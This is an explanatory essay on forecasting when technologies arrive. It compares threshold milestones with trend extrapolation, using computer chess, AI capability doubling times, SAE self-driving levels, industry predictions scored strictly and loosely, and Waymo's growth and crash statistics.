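# Thresholds and Trends in Predicting When a Technology Will Arrive

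## Two ways to ask when a technology will arrive

Technological forecasting means estimating when a new technology will arrive and how well it will work. Forecasters can choose a threshold and ask when the technology will reach it, or they can measure an ability and ask how fast it is improving. Computer chess is a convenient example because people forecast it both ways over several decades and the outcome is now known.

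In chess, the threshold was beating the world champion. IBM's computer Deep Blue crossed it in May 1997, when it beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match at normal tournament speed. AI Impacts dates superhuman chess from that match in *Historic trends in chess AI*, but its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the year as 2006. The later date is based on Elo ratings. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) explains that these are calculated from the results of games, and that a player with a higher rating is more likely to win. A beginner has about 800 points, and the human record is 2882. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. In 2006 its leading program, Rybka 1.2, was rated 2902, and the best human rating at the time was Kasparov's 2851. The comparison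 is rough because the program earned its rating mostly against other programs, while Kasparov earned his against people. Still, it tests whether the machine was the stronger player overall, which six games in 1997 could not.

The two dates are nine years apart, yet the programs improved quite steadily over those years. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the Swedish ratings between 1984 and 2018 and found none as large as ten years of ordinary progress. The largest, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary progress, and part of it came from a change of hardware.

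Beating the world champion is a *threshold milestone*, a specific achievement that a technology either has or has not reached, while the Elo rating is a *continuous measure* that can rise gradually.

Forecasters who considered only the threshold made predictions that were both too early and too late. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, which was thirty years too soon. In an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon called that year's predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. Garry Kasparov was too pessimistic about computers. When a reporter asked him in January 1988 whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered "No way", according to Scientific American (1990). Ten months later the grandmaster Bent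 Larsen lost to the computer Deep Thought.

David Levy, a chess master who wrote about computer chess, worked from the ratings instead. According to a message quoted by Hyatt (1993) in an online discussion, in 1986 Levy took the ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985, extended the trend to the level of a world champion and got 1994. That was three years early by the match and twelve by the Swedish list. It is a good forecast, but only one, and people tend to remember the ones that came close. Levy also had almost two decades of ratings, while Simon and Newell made their prediction in about the year that the first complete chess program appeared. He still needed a threshold, because he couldn't get a date from the ratings until he had decided which rating counted as a champion's.

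### What counts as arrival

Anyone who forecasts when a threshold will be crossed has to define what counts as crossing it. Forecasters call the written definition a *resolution criterion*. The forecasting website Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, recommends checking whether even a clairvoyant could give the question a definite answer, a test it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test. Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies before 2050.

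Loosely worded predictions can be hard to judge. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product, such as meat grown from cells, for under $100. As the date approached, they could not tell who should win, because it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or how often was "regularly". They needed an arbiter, as *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether the driverless taxi company Waymo will "expand to London". This could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and those would come months apart.

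The London example is ambiguous in a way that recurs with almost every new technology, because one milestone often merges three dates:

- The capability date is when a system can first do the task.
- The availability date is when the system is on sale or in service.
- The impact date is when enough people use it to change the economy.

Deep Blue's win gives a capability date for chess. The 2006 rating is closer to an availability date, since Rybka ran on the kind of computer people had at home. A company that promises Level 5 driving (the highest level on SAE International's scale of driving automation) by a certain year could mean a working prototype, a taxi service or the end of most human driving.

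The date a technology first works and the date its effects appear are sometimes nearly the same. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the example of the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect neither a clear arrival nor immediate effects from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy, because firms had to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will take decades too. They could be wrong, since AI needs no new wires into every building and may spread faster than electricity did. Faster spread would bring the two dates closer together, but a forecast about jobs would still need a different resolution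 criterion from a forecast about what a model can do in a laboratory.

### Turning a trend into a date

To get a date from a continuous measure, a forecaster chooses a value and works out when the measure will reach it. Suppose a quantity stands at x today and doubles every d months. After t months it will stand at x × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to the threshold T and solving for t gives

t = d × log2(T/x)

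where log2(T/x) is the number of doublings still to come.

Suppose a quantity stands at 1, the threshold is 32 and the doubling time is six months. Going from 1 to 32 takes five doublings, so the wait is 30 months. If one person puts the threshold at 32 and another puts it at 128, their dates differ by two doublings, or 12 months. If they agree on 32 but the doubling time is really nine months, the wait is 45 months.

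| Doubling time | Wait from 1 to 32 | Extra wait if the threshold is four times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 45 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 15 months | 6 months |

Getting the threshold wrong by a given factor shifts the forecast by the same number of months however far away the threshold is, while getting the doubling time wrong changes the whole wait in proportion. The doubling time therefore matters most when the threshold is distant, but the threshold's definition matters more as it gets closer. If the quantity in the example had already reached 16, it would need one more doubling, or six months. Mistaking the doubling time for nine months would then add only three months to the forecast, but the fourfold disagreement about the threshold would still shift it by 12 months, twice the expected wait.

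The table also shows that a vague threshold adds less uncertainty to the predicted date when progress is fast. The AI evaluation group METR relied on this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months. The paper states that a tenfold error in the measurements would move the forecast by only about two years, which is 3.3 doublings at that rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, at which the same error would move the forecast by one year. METR's forecast was more sensitive to the slope of the trend. When METR fitted the trend to the data from 2024 and 2025 alone, its predicted date for month-long tasks moved about two and a half years earlier.

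All this assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but every real exponential levels off eventually. *Technological forecasting*, an entry on the website LessWrong, warns that the early part of a curve that will later level off looks just like an exponential. A forecaster therefore has to consider what could slow the growth before it reaches the threshold, which the past data may not show.

The arithmetic also assumes that people who disagree about the threshold disagree about one number on one scale. People who argue about AGI often use different scales. One cares about paid work, another about how efficiently a system learns something new. Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, remarks that this once seemed harmless, because an AI that improved smoothly at everything, as a child does on the way to becoming a graduate, would meet all the definitions at about the same time. But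 AI is far better at some things than at others, so years could pass between its meeting one definition and the next, even while progress on any single measure is fast. Toner compares the concept to a cloud, whose fuzziness hardly matters from far off but matters a great deal from inside. The formula shows that vagueness also matters more as the threshold gets closer on a single scale, because the wait shrinks while the error from a vague threshold stays the same size.

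The choice of scale also matters. Elo ratings rise roughly linearly, so the calculation for chess is simpler. The time remaining is the number of points still needed divided by the points gained per year. Programs went from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, a gain of about 43 points a year, so a 100-point disagreement over what rating makes a champion would have moved the date by a little over two years. (The 800 rating comes from Moravec (1998), in a figure from the book *Robot*, and AI Impacts could not find where Moravec got it.) But on the Elo scale, every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds.

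Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI is a true scale of ability, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. A higher score is good evidence that a model is better, but poor evidence of how much better. This undermines claims that AI has become "twice as capable". It matters less for forecasting a date, because rescaling the axis does not change when the curve crosses a given threshold. But it does affect the choice of threshold. To predict when AI will be able to run a research project, a forecaster has to guess which score corresponds to that ability, and the trend does not help with that guess.

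### Acting on a forecast

Governments and companies also write thresholds into rules. A *trigger* is a rule that requires a stated action once a technology crosses a threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the form that several AI companies have adopted: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then the company must have certain protections in place or delay the model. Its worked example is an AI model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

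For this purpose, a threshold has advantages over a trend. People who expect the danger next year can sign the same commitment as people who think it will never come, because it requires little of the doubters beyond some testing. They can also sign it now, before anyone has a finished product to lose. A threshold with a good resolution criterion also makes it possible to score forecasters afterwards by checking whether the event happened by the stated date.

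Protections against a dangerous ability take months or years to build. The practical tests for that ability are usually easier than the real thing, so a model may pass them some time before it is dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment's paper suggests leaving a buffer by acting when test results indicate that the capability is near. By the formula, a company that starts work on its protections when a model reaches a quarter of the threshold has two doublings left, which is a year's warning if ability doubles every six months. If ability doubles every three months, the company has only half a year, and it would have to start at one sixteenth of the threshold to get a full year. Testing also has to become more frequent, because with a three-month doubling time and a test every six months, ability can quadruple between tests. Fast progress makes the forecast date less sensitive to vague wording,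 but it also shortens the warning.

A company with a trigger therefore also needs some estimate of the trend, or it cannot know when to begin hiring. Forecasting the trend also lets forecasters find out early that they are wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that by the end of the year the best AI model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time could do this for tasks of about five hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) dropped the forecast with ten months left and guessed more than 100 hours instead. The new measurement was uncertain, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks left that were hard enough for the model, but it still gave Cotra a reason to revise the forecast.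 Someone who had predicted only that AI would replace software engineers by 2030 would have had nothing definite to check in March.

A measure also records partial progress. In 1996 no computer had won a match against the world champion, so a yes-or-no test would have shown no progress since 1957, even though chess programs' ratings had risen most of the way to the champion's.

The choice between using a threshold and using a trend raises the same three questions for driverless cars, AGI and the rules on advanced AI. Which approach led to more accurate forecasts? Did naming a milestone change how much money investors committed, or when they paid it? Did the triggers in policies and laws take effect while there was still time to act? The historical evidence is too limited to answer these fully, because hardly anyone makes the same forecast both ways under the same conditions. A company that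 is raising money may prefer a bold milestone and an early date, in which case the error comes from its optimism as much as from the form of the prediction.

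## Predictions of self-driving cars by automation level

Forecasters who predict driverless cars usually name or imply a level of automation. The levels come from J3016, a standard that the engineering body SAE International first issued in January 2014. The standard defines precisely who drives at each level, but it leaves out much of what a forecaster needs, so "Level 4 by 2021" is a less exact milestone than its official definition suggests.

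SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines a system's level by how much of the "dynamic driving task" it performs, who takes over when it fails or reaches its limits, and whether it has such limits. The dynamic driving task consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it.

| Level | Who drives | Who takes over if something goes wrong | Where it works |
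|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person | The person | No set limits |
| 1 | A person, while the system either steers or controls speed | The person | Limited conditions |
| 2 | A person, who supervises while the system steers and controls speed | The person | Limited conditions |
| 3 | The system | A person, when the system requests it | Limited conditions |
| 4 | The system | The system | Limited conditions |
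| 5 | The system | The system | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but has to be ready to take over, which Level 4 doesn't require. If a Level 4 motorway system reaches the end of the motorway and that person is asleep, the car brings itself to a safe stop.

The limits in the last column make up the *operational design domain*, the roads, places, speeds and weather the maker designed the system for. SAE sets no minimum domain for Level 4. A car that parks itself in one garage qualifies, and so does a shuttle on a fixed route around a university campus. SAE notes that driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, so "Level 4 by 2021", read literally, was already true when it was predicted. A taxi that works in one mapped suburb gets the same label as one that works across a whole country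 except in snow. SAE advises giving the domain along with the level, but many forecasters left it out.

A Level 5 system has to drive anywhere in its region of the world, at any hour and in any weather, that a typically skilled person could. It may pull over and wait during a white-out, as a human driver would. SAE still counts a car as Level 5 if it can use every road in the United States and only legal or business reasons keep it out of Canada. If the car stayed off snowy roads because its sensors didn't work well enough in snow, it would be Level 4, no matter how many miles of road it covered.

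The manufacturer assigns a car's automation level according to what it designed the system to do, and SAE says that no set of tests could determine the level. A Level 5 design keeps its label even if the car encounters a road it can't handle, and a prototype can count as Level 4 even while a test driver sits ready to intervene. This approach makes sense for engineers and lawyers, who want to know who is supposed to be driving. But it gives forecasters no resolution criterion, so anyone who scores their predictions has to supply one.

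### What forecasters expected

*Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, by Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, has the fullest collection of these predictions. The team searched three databases for peer-reviewed articles published between January 1990 and September 2022 and got 2,030 results. A search of a transport research database added 391 reports. They read 633 of these in full and found 100 with a forecast for passenger vehicles in the United States or worldwide. Most of the 100 only repeated someone else's forecast, so the team traced those forecasts to their sources. This gave 67 original timelines from 43 sources.

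Six of the timelines, published between 1967 and 1997, concern automated highways, on which cars would drive themselves close together. The rest fall into three groups that roughly match the capability, availability and impact dates in the previous section. Eight predict when the technology will be ready, 27 predict when people will be able to buy or use it, and 26 predict what share of vehicles, travel or sales it will have.

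Where a source gave a range of years, Agrawal and colleagues recorded the first year as the optimistic prediction and the last as the conservative one. These are the optimistic predictions of commercial availability, counted in years from the date of the forecast:

| Level | Number of predictions | Median wait | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 years | 4–9 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 years | 0–9 |
| 4 or 5 | 9 | 4 years | 0–12 |
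| 5 | 8 | 13 years | 8–28 |

Forecasters saw Level 5 as harder, since they expected it to take eight years longer than Level 4. The forecasts too vague to place at either level had the shortest median. That may be chance, because every group is tiny and the reviewers inferred the level from context when a source didn't name one. Medians from such small groups are unreliable. For technical readiness, for example, the median wait was 6.5 years for Level 4 (two forecasts) and 6 years for Level 5 (three forecasts), which would mean that the harder system would be ready first.

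Agrawal and colleagues searched newspapers and press releases from 2010 to September 2022 for the industry's own predictions. There were too many to collect systematically, so they took a sample of 36 from the main companies operating in the United States and warned that it might be biased. Newspapers probably prefer bold predictions, which would make the industry look more optimistic than it was. The median predicted wait was 4.5 years for private cars (20 predictions) and 3.5 years for ride-hailing, taxis and deliveries (10 predictions). It was 1.5 years for the technology alone, but four of those six predictions came from Tesla, all with waits of two years or less, so that median mostly reflects Tesla's predictions.

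By the reviewers' count, none of the industry predictions of commercial availability that were due by September 2022 had come true. They marked 23 of the 36 predictions as missed, including five about the technology alone. (They left unmarked, without explanation, a 2017 forecast by Renault-Nissan and Microsoft of self-driving taxis in cities by 2020.) This is weaker evidence against the industry's forecasts than it seems, because short-range predictions come due first. Of the 23 missed predictions, 22 were for five years ahead or less. Most of the companies that predicted eight years or more ahead had named dates that had not yet arrived.

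### Scoring the predictions again

The reviewers' verdict also depends on reading the predictions strictly. In 2015 Mark Fields, then chief executive of Ford, predicted that self-driving cars would be available in pre-defined areas by 2020, though not necessarily from Ford. Agrawal and colleagues scored this as missed, but they also record that in October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix. That service fits the prediction unless "available" means that people can buy the car. In 2017 Ford and the software company Argo AI made a more specific forecast, that Ford would have Level 4 vehicles in production for ride-hailing by 2021. That forecast failed on any reading, and Ford gave up on full self-driving in October 2022, taking a loss of $2.7 billion.

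The predictions that came due after the review's cut-off can also be scored strictly or loosely. Under strict scoring, people must be able to buy or ride in the predicted vehicle without anyone on board having to be ready to take over, and if a company promised the vehicle, that company must provide it. Under loose scoring, any company can provide it, a taxi counts as a car, the service area can be small, and remote staff can help. Much of the evidence comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who publishes a yearly review of his own forecasts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts only three self-driving taxi services in the United States in recent years: Waymo, Amazon's Zoox, and General Motors' Cruise, which has since closed.

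| Prediction | Due | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel (2012): driverless cars commercially available | 2022 | Missed | Met by Waymo's taxis |
| Motional (2020): taxi service with Lyft in major US cities | 2023 | Missed | Met by Waymo and Cruise |
| Aurora (2019): self-driving taxis on the road | 2024 | Missed | Met by Waymo |
| Continental (2016): automated cars on controlled-access highways | 2025 | Missed | Arguably met by Level 3 cars |
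| Nissan (2016): driverless cars commercially available | 2025 | Missed | Met by Waymo's taxis |
| Renault-Nissan and Microsoft (2017): driverless taxis available | 2025 | Missed | Met by Waymo |

All six predictions fail on the strict reading but pass on the loose one. Continental's pass is the most doubtful, because it depends on counting Level 3 as automated driving, as the reviewers do, and on a Level 3 car having reached the European market, which *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) mentions. The loose reading is also generous because it fits what Waymo later built, which nobody could have known in 2016. It would not satisfy a buyer waiting for a driverless Nissan. Two other predictions, by Honda for 2025 and Pony.ai for 2023, are about vehicles ready for or in production, so the taxi services now running do not show whether they came true.

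In 2013, Nissan expected to sell self-driving "features" by 2020, a term loose enough to include driver assistance. In 2016, its chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, expected self-driving cars fit for cities by the same year. The reviewers marked both predictions as missed. Waymo's Phoenix service would make the city forecast correct on a loose reading, but again only as a taxi service from another company.

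General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, said in 2021 that the company would sell self-driving cars to private buyers by 2030, a deadline that has not yet passed. The reviewers class this as Level 4 or 5. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* that GM's "eyes-off" system will start on that model. Carmakers have used "eyes off" for Level 3, so GM may have only a couple of years to move from Level 3 to Level 4.

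Elon Musk's predictions for Tesla were wrong under almost any interpretation. *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a 2019 post by Brooks, quotes a list of them from The Ringer. In 2015 Musk predicted "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 he said that people would be able to sleep in their Teslas in about two years. In April 2019 he promised that a million cars would be on the road the next year, reliable enough that "no one needs to pay attention". This last prediction is correct only if we count cars that had the hardware, regardless of what their software could do.

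Many people took the 2019 promise to mean a million driverless taxis, and Brooks responded with a forecast specific enough to check. He predicted that on December 31, 2020, there would be zero Tesla taxis that had no safety driver, took paying members of the public where they wanted to go, and shared ordinary streets with human drivers. He was right. Tesla did not start a taxi service until 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the front passenger seat. In mid-2026, according to Brooks, its taxis still had a person inside or in a car following them.

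Sources disagree about what Chris Urmson, who led Google's car project and then the start-up Aurora, predicted. Agrawal and colleagues write that in 2014 he forecast that driverless cars would be everywhere by 2019, when his son would reach driving age, so his son would not need a license. The Ringer reports that he "once hoped" for this by 2020. It did not happen, but it counts as a forecasting error only if he predicted it rather than hoped for it.

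By 2019 Urmson was talking about "30 to 50 years". Brooks took this as a date for Level 5 and argued that AGI must be even further off, since a machine with human-level abilities ought to be able to drive. A reader of the post replied with a fuller quotation, in which Urmson expected "small-scale deployments in the next five years" and then a gradual phasing-in over 30 to 50. Urmson doesn't mention Level 5 there, and the reader's interpretation seems better. On that interpretation, the first part of the forecast came true when Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020.

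Urmson also gave different numbers for how many cars he expected by about 2024, from hundreds in the headline of a Forbes interview to "tens of thousands" in another interview. Brooks guesses that Waymo had perhaps 1,000 cars on the road in San Francisco at the end of 2025, so hundreds was about right for 2024 and tens of thousands was far too many.

John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive at the time, rejected Level 5 as a target. Agrawal and colleagues report that he said in 2018 that a car able to drive in any condition without human help would never exist. On a conference panel that year he was less absolute, saying he was not sure anyone would ever achieve it. Two years later his company was running cars without drivers in Phoenix. A person could reject Level 5 and still expect driverless taxis soon, a distinction often obscured in debates about when "self-driving cars" will arrive. Krafcik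 also had a commercial reason to play down Level 5, since Waymo was preparing to sell rides in a limited area. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) still describes Level 5 as hard to achieve, and according to Brooks nobody claims to have reached it.

### Brooks's own predictions

On January 1, 2018 Brooks published a table of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than". Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, gives the latest scores, as of mid-2026. These are the ones about driverless taxis:

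| Event in the United States | No earlier than | Brooks's score |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi service in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Correct |
| Services in 10 major cities, using cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Correct |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
| Service in one major city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | No longer open, apparently claimed as correct |
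| Services on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |

The 50-city prediction is the best specified. Brooks needed both that threshold and a trend in the number of cities served to call the result early. Waymo served five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow from ten to 50 during 2027 to prove him wrong. By the formula in the previous section, a company that doubles its cities every year needs about 2.3 years to go from 10 to 50, so it would get there in 2029.

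The prediction for 2032 is harder to score. Brooks admits that Waymo already has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. But he no longer counted the prediction as open in mid-2026, and he seems to claim it as correct because remote staff help the cars. He thinks that is not what companies promised or what Level 4 means. He also found on two dozen rides in 2025 that the car chose where to pick him up and rarely stopped right at his house.

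The complaint about pick-ups is fair, because the prediction specified a free choice. The complaint about remote staff fits J3016 less well. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that SAE distinguishes remote driving, in which a person elsewhere takes over the whole driving task, from remote assistance, in which that person only advises a car that is unsure where to go. A Level 4 car may have remote assistance, but if it relied on a remote person to take over when something went wrong, it would be Level 3. Waymo's staff tell cars to do things like ignore a dead traffic light, which sounds like assistance.

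Brooks has a stronger case on practical grounds. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog built up. Stationary cars blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended the service. A city or an investor would want to know about this dependence on human help but could not learn of it from the label "Level 4".

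By mid-2026 Brooks had relaxed his rule for the 50-city prediction to accept services with remote helpers, but not ones with a safety driver in the front seats. He has not applied the relaxed rule to the 2032 prediction. If he did, the outcome would depend on how freely riders must be able to choose their pick-up location.

Brooks's record also benefits from the form of his predictions. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the date given, so an extreme pessimist would score perfectly. Only one of the 18 predictions in his table on cars also has a date by which the event should happen. He predicted that a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now says this prediction is "in grave danger". Still, he took a real risk with his dates in 2018, when many executives were promising the same things much sooner. He keeps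 a list of 20 such promises that was current in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of those as fulfilled, though he judges them as strictly as his own predictions.

### Whether the levels mislead

Kim and colleagues review work by several researchers who blame the levels themselves for some of the confusion. Stayton and Stilgoe argued in 2020 that the scale implies that automation advances in a straight line, that it directly replaces human work and that more of it is better. Hopkins and Schwanen argued in 2021 that J3016 is written from an engineer's point of view and is hard for ordinary consumers to interpret. Kim and colleagues also cite them on the misconception that the ultimate goal is to replace the driver completely. Someone who sees the levels as regular steps will expect Level 5 to come soon after Level 4, but going from driving in one suburb to driving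 everywhere may take longer than all the earlier steps together.

SAE's standard describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name kinds of feature and imply nothing about merit, sophistication or order of deployment. One car can have features at several levels. A Level 3 system that works in bad weather on open roads may be a greater technical achievement than a Level 4 shuttle on a closed track. SAE also rules out fractions such as Level 2.5, so a company can't use the scale to report progress between levels.

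This is a fair account of the standard's contents, but SAE has not always presented the standard that way. When it announced the original version, SAE promised "a step-wise progression through the levels", according to OEM Off-Highway's *Automated Driving Levels of Driving Automation Are Defined*. Readers still treat the numbers as a ranking, according to Kim and colleagues, which seems hard to avoid when the scale runs from "no" to "full" automation.

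SAE International has since changed its short description of Level 4 from "High Driving Automation" to one that begins "Automated driving under defined conditions", in the September 2026 edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. The new wording indicates that Level 4 has limits but doesn't specify them.

There is good evidence that the public is confused, but less evidence that the levels cause the confusion. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when not even a Level 3 car was on sale there. Product names are another likely cause, since drivers feel less responsible when a system's name contains "auto" instead of "assist". No one has found clearly better labels, either. One study that Kim and colleagues describe tested alternatives and found no ideal term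 for Levels 2, 3 or 4.

Forecasts were already too early before the levels existed, so the levels cannot be the original reason for the error. Four of the six forecasts of automated highways from 1967 to 1997 predicted when the technology would be ready, and the optimistic version of each put it within ten years. In 2012, two years before SAE issued J3016, Google expected self-driving cars to be commercially available before 2017. The historian Jameson Wetmore remarked in 2016 that for fifty years someone had always been saying that such cars were twenty years away. The levels did make forecasts sound more exact than they were, and made it easier to argue afterwards about whether they had come true.

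### Why the dates were too early

Companies may predict early arrival because promising a product soon can attract investors, partners and customers. Tesla had a particularly direct incentive because, according to Brooks, many buyers paid for its self-driving software hoping that their cars would soon work as taxis. The industry's predictions in the review have a median wait of 4 years, compared with 6 years for those in published articles and reports, which came mostly from researchers and government agencies. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that financial interest is one reason for the gap. Another, they suggest, is that researchers and officials had less up-to-date information about the technology and relied on how earlier inventions had spread.

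Incentive isn't the whole explanation, because people with nothing to sell were also wrong. None of the deployment timelines that the reviewers checked had been met, whether a company or a public body had made them. The two-year gap is also small compared with how late the cars have been, and may be partly because the two groups were forecasting different things. Ford's $2.7 billion loss suggests that some executives believed their own predictions, although they were risking their shareholders' money.

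Independent forecasters were also wrong, because they misjudged the technology. A car that can handle nearly every situation makes an impressive demonstration, but a taxi service also has to handle the rare ones. The engineer Ernst Dickmanns was already reporting a car that drove itself at 90 km/h on a German autobahn in 1987. In Brooks's view, the gap between average performance and performance in unusual situations delayed deployment after that.

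According to its figures from 2019, Uber was aiming for one human intervention every 13 miles and was far from achieving it. If interventions came at random at that rate, about a third of five-mile rides would need at least one. At one intervention every 1,300 miles, about one ride in 260 would need one, and a passenger who took a single ride probably couldn't tell that system from a perfect one.

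Regulation and the pandemic also contributed to the delays. Only 19 states had passed laws on testing by July 2022, and lockdowns reduced demand for taxis. Both could delay a launch, and Brooks reports that Tesla could not get permits for several cities in 2025. But they explain much less about why Tesla missed its own dates for the technology itself. Waymo still opened its Phoenix service to the public in the first year of the pandemic.

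Technical misjudgment probably accounts for most of the error, and commercial incentives probably made the companies' predicted dates a few years earlier still. The evidence can't fully separate the two, because the people who knew the technology best mostly worked for companies that were selling it. Forecasters who wanted to check the technical side themselves needed to know how often the cars required human help. Brooks expects that rate to determine whether driverless taxis make a profit. He believes a person steps in every few miles, but the companies do not publicize the figure.

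## How driverless cars came into service

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by November 2026 it was carrying passengers in about 15 metropolitan areas of the United States. Its cars were at SAE Level 4 the whole time, so a forecaster who watched only the level would have seen no change in six years, even though the service grew in miles, rides, cities and types of road.

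The launch years in the table below come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its own study. The mileage is Waymo's own count of miles driven without a human driver. It comes from *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues; Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*; CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025); and the safety page that Waymo keeps up to date. The ride counts come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* and Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

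| Year | Driverless miles so far | Rides per week | Cities and roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | – | Phoenix opens to the public |
| 2021 | – | – | Phoenix only |
| 2022 | – | – | San Francisco added |
| 2023 | 7 million (October) | 10,000 (May) | Los Angeles added |
| 2024 | 22 million | – | Limited service in Austin |
| 2025 | 127 million (September) | 250,000 (April) | Freeways open in three areas |
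| 2026 | 271 million (June) | Over 500,000 (November) | 13 or 15 areas, with freeways in five until November |

The ride counts can be used to check a trend forecast. Rides grew 25-fold between May 2023 and April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek calculated that at this rate they could reach a million a week by early 2026. The starting figures were accurate, but growth slowed. Rides doubled only roughly once in the next 19 months, and in November 2026 they were still only somewhat above half a million a week.

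This slowdown is hard to see in total mileage, which keeps rising even when weekly mileage falls. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through March 2026, so its cars drove about 51 million in the next three months to reach 271 million, or a little under 4 million a week. Some months earlier, when it reported 170 million miles, Waymo was already driving over 4 million a week. The 271 million miles cover only Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, so some of the growth may have been in newer cities that the total leaves out.

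The number of cities is also hard to extrapolate. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 areas in November 2026, up from five major cities in 2025. At that rate, Waymo would reach 50 around November 2027, just early enough to prove Brooks's 50-city prediction wrong. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13, which would put the date in early 2028 and make Brooks right. Brooks will probably be right either way, because only the biggest cities count and adding 35 of them in a year is much harder than adding ten.

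Driverless taxis are still a tiny part of traffic. *Autonomous vehicle timeline* (2025) estimates that about one in 30,000 miles driven in the United States was autonomous. If that share doubled every year, it would reach half of all miles in about 14 years. If it tripled every year, as Waymo's mileage roughly did from 2014 to 2019, it would take nine.

Tesla is well behind Waymo. In mid-2026, its taxis still had a person on board or in a following car. In China, Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025. That was close to Waymo's volume in California, which was over a million rides a month, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Comparing how well the cars drive is harder because US regulators require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles.

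### Crashes compared with human drivers

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 the company estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone. These figures include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it has to file with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. For the human rate, it uses police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. This adjustment slightly favors Waymo. Without it, the human rate would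 be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The airbag comparison, which has no such adjustment, shows an 82% reduction.

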